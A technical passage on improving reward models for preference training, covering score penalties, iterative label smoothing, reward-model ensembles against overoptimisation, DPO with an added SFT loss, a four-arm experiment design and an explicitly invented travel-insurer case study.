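If four answers score 100, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 25 and the penalty is 625λ. The penalty discourages a single extreme score and removes the arbitrary zero point. It doesn't directly limit the gap between two answers, since scores of 100 and −100 average to zero. The researchers attribute the benefit to a side effect, which is that the network's internal representations stay more uniform in size.

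They applied the penalty to a reward model with 8 billion parameters and measured accuracy on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs differ only subtly.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty lowers accuracy on easy pairs and raises it on hard ones. This can be worthwhile, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicted the trained policy's quality. With λ at 0.001, a small policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 8.4% to 9.0%, but its answers became 39% shorter. The model without the penalty was a public one trained by another team, so other settings may have contributed to these differences.

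Results elsewhere vary. *BaseReward* (2025) tests a similar penalty on a reward model for images and text and leaves it out of the default recipe. *reWordBench* (2025) regularises the reward model differently, by training it to give paraphrases similar scores. This also made the model more robust to other changes in wording, and a language model judge preferred answers produced with the regularised reward model. Robustness didn't improve on safety questions, which were missing from the training data.

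Noisy labels call for something else. In iterative data smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, the reward model gradually revises its own training labels. After each epoch,

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · the model's prediction

where β here is a step size, unrelated to the KL coefficient. Suppose that a person preferred answer A, so the label is 1, and the model gives A a 60% chance. With β at 0.7, the value the researchers used, the new label is 0.72. The best-fitting lead for A is then 0.94 points instead of infinity. In their experiments with language models, the loss on new comparisons kept falling long after ordinary training had begun to overfit. Policies trained on the smoothed reward also kept improving after policies trained on the ordinary one had started to decline.

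Smoothing can do harm when a rare label is correct. Suppose the reward model values quality and length equally, and a person chooses a better answer over a worse one that is three units longer. The model gives that choice only a 12% chance, so smoothing reduces its label from 1 to 0.38, and the next epoch trains the model towards the wrong answer. Smoothing would treat a misclick the same way. A developer who has paid for carefully chosen comparisons should therefore not smooth the labels. Training with smoothing also has to stop before the rewards converge. If people disagree at all about a pair, the rewards settle only when they are equal, so a long enough run would erase the preference.

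An ensemble protects against errors that one reward model makes and others don't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models trained with different random seeds. The table uses made-up scores to show why the choice of method matters.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
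|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer that exploits one copy | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The exploit has the higher average, but the good answer ranks higher on both cautious scores. In the experiments, a larger reward model supplied the true rewards, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs to simulate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The cautious scores prevented overoptimisation in this setting, but averaging didn't when labels were noisy.

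With PPO, the cautious scores also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop the decline completely. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement. The experiments used small Pythia models, with reward models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

Four additional frozen copies of a 7-billion-parameter reward model take about 56 gigabytes, while AIHF with PPO needs an extra 98 gigabytes. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its copies share, but demonstrations can if they contain the missing information.

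### Adding an SFT loss to preference training

Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model to regularise. Regularized Preference Optimization, the 2024 method by Zhihan Liu and colleagues that matches Direct AIHF, adds an SFT loss to DPO. They derive it by seeking a policy that does well even under an unfavourable reward that fits the comparisons.

The extra loss matters because the DPO loss depends only on how the log-probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the other answer. Suppose training lowers the first by 10 and the second by 40. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. An SFT loss on that answer with a weight of 0.1 adds 1.0, so the total loss rises. A weight of 0.01 adds only 0.1, so the total still falls.

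A developer can apply the SFT loss to demonstrations or, if there are none, to the preferred answers in the comparisons. It is unclear how much this helps, because there are doubts about Direct AIHF's lead over DPO.

### Four questions to ask first

A few hundred human judgements can settle much of the choice before anyone trains a policy.

The developer should first use the learning curve and the test on the policy's own outputs to find out whether comparisons are scarce or off-policy. If accuracy is still rising with more data, and is similar on old pairs and on the policy's answers, the comparisons are scarce, and the natural remedies are synthetic data and better-chosen questions. If accuracy has levelled off on old pairs but is much lower on the policy's answers, copying the old pairs won't help, and the next labels should go to answers from the current policy. If accuracy is good on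 both and training still fails, extreme scores are a more likely cause, and regularisation or an ensemble takes less work than joint training.

The next question is whether the demonstrations are better than what the reward model has already seen. People can compare each demonstration with the current policy's answer to the same prompt, without knowing which is which. With 300 such judgements, the share favouring the demonstrations has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Joint training relies on the demonstrations being better than the policy's answers. If people choose the demonstration 70% of the time, that contrast is mostly right. At 50% it is noise, and below that it trains the reward model in the wrong direction. The demonstrations should also cover the prompts that the policy will practise on. Expert answers about tax law contribute little to a reward for medical questions.

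Experts and raters may also want different things, which the developer can check by having both groups judge the same pairs. If raters agree with each other 74% of the time and with the experts 72% of the time, one reward can plausibly serve both. If they agree with the experts only 58% of the time, the developer has to decide whose judgement should count before combining the data. For example, experts might reasonably decide what a correct drug dose is, and patients might decide whether the explanation is clear.

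Finally, joint training requires enough compute for repeated generation. If the demonstrations pass both checks but the developer lacks that compute, adding them once to the reward data, or using DPO with an SFT loss, gives part of the possible benefit. If the developer also has the compute, joint training is worth testing.

### A test with four arms

The test should separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of updating the reward during reinforcement learning. That takes four training runs, or arms:

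- **Staged:** the reward model learns from comparisons and then stays fixed.
- **Pooled:** the reward model also learns from demonstrations, each paired with an answer from the SFT model, and then stays fixed.
- **Refreshed:** the reward model learns from comparisons only, but developers keep updating it while the policy trains.
- **Joint:** the reward model learns from comparisons and demonstrations, and the updates continue while the policy trains. Each demonstration is now paired with the current policy's answer.

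All four arms use the demonstrations for SFT, so they start from the same policy. The refreshed arm needs new comparisons during reinforcement learning, so the developer can reserve part of the labelling budget. The staged and pooled arms use that part before reinforcement learning, on the SFT model's answers, while the refreshed and joint arms use it during reinforcement learning, on the policy's latest answers. Every arm then uses the same number of human labels. Collecting labels during reinforcement learning makes the joint arm slightly different from AIHF, which collects no new labels. To test AIHF as published, a developer can give the joint arm all its comparisons at the start and compare it mainly with the pooled arm.

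The arms should use the same policy optimiser, KL penalty and total computation. Any time saved in the staged and pooled arms can go into longer reinforcement learning. For each arm, an independent judge picks the best saved version using one set of prompts and scores it on another.

With 1,000 judgements per arm against a common opponent, the win rates of two arms can differ by about 4.4 percentage points by chance alone, at the usual 95% level. Variation between training runs adds to this, so each arm needs at least two or three random seeds. Four thousand judgements may also cost more than the scarce human comparisons used for training. A stronger language model can make most of the judgements if people check a sample.

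| Result | Likely meaning | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| All four are about equal | The reward model wasn't what held the policy back, or the test was too small | Keep the staged pipeline |
| Pooled and joint are equally good and beat the others | The extra data helps, and updating doesn't | Add demonstrations once |
| Refreshed and joint are equally good and beat the others | New labels on current answers help, and demonstrations don't | Keep collecting comparisons |
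| Joint gains about as much as pooled and refreshed added together | Both changes help, independently | Use both, or the cheaper one |
| Joint gains clearly more than that sum | Demonstrations are worth more against the policy's latest answers | Use joint training |
| Pooled or joint does worse than the same arm without demonstrations | The demonstrations are biased, too weak or easy to recognise by style | Fix them or leave them out |

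Li and colleagues compared only the first and last arms, while Ibarz and colleagues came close to comparing the refreshed and joint arms in Atari.

### An invented case

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A travel insurer wants an 8-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions about claims. The insurer has 12,000 replies written by senior claims staff and 4,000 comparisons in which customers chose between answers from an older model. It can pay for 2,000 more comparisons.

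The reward model ranks 71% of held-out comparisons correctly, up from 70% with half the data, but only 60% of pairs from the current SFT model. The existing comparisons are off-policy, and more comparisons like them would add little. The insurer collects 1,000 of its new comparisons on the SFT model's answers, and accuracy on such pairs rises to 66%.

Next, customers compare staff replies with the SFT model's replies to 300 questions. They choose the staff reply for 76% of the 225 ordinary questions but only 44% of the 75 questions about rejected claims. Staff write stiffly about rejected claims because a careless sentence could commit the company to pay. On this topic, customers agree with staff 58% of the time and with each other 74%. The insurer keeps the 3,000 demonstrations about rejected claims for SFT but leaves them out of the reward data, which leaves 9,000 for the reward model.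 It also has staff review any promises in the model's replies.

Ten rounds of training, with four answers of 250 tokens to each of 9,000 prompts, come to 90 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per second this takes 12.5 hours, which is short enough for the insurer to run the four arms. Two arms use the last 1,000 comparisons before reinforcement learning, and the other two use them during it. A stronger model judges 1,000 answers from each final policy against the SFT model's answers, and customers check 300 of its judgments.

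| Arm | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Staged | 56% |
| Pooled | 62% |
| Refreshed | 59% |
| Joint | 64% |

Demonstrations add 6 points when the reward is fixed and 5 when it is refreshed, both more than chance would easily produce. Refreshing the reward adds 3 points without demonstrations and 2 with them, and the average of 2.5 is below the 3.1 points that chance could explain. So the insurer adds the demonstrations to its reward data once and keeps the staged pipeline.

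If the joint policy had won 72% of the time, demonstrations would have added 13 points with a refreshed reward and 6 with a fixed one. That 7-point difference is slightly more than the 6.2 points chance could explain. The insurer would then have good reason to repeat the test with new random seeds and, if the result held, to pay for joint training.
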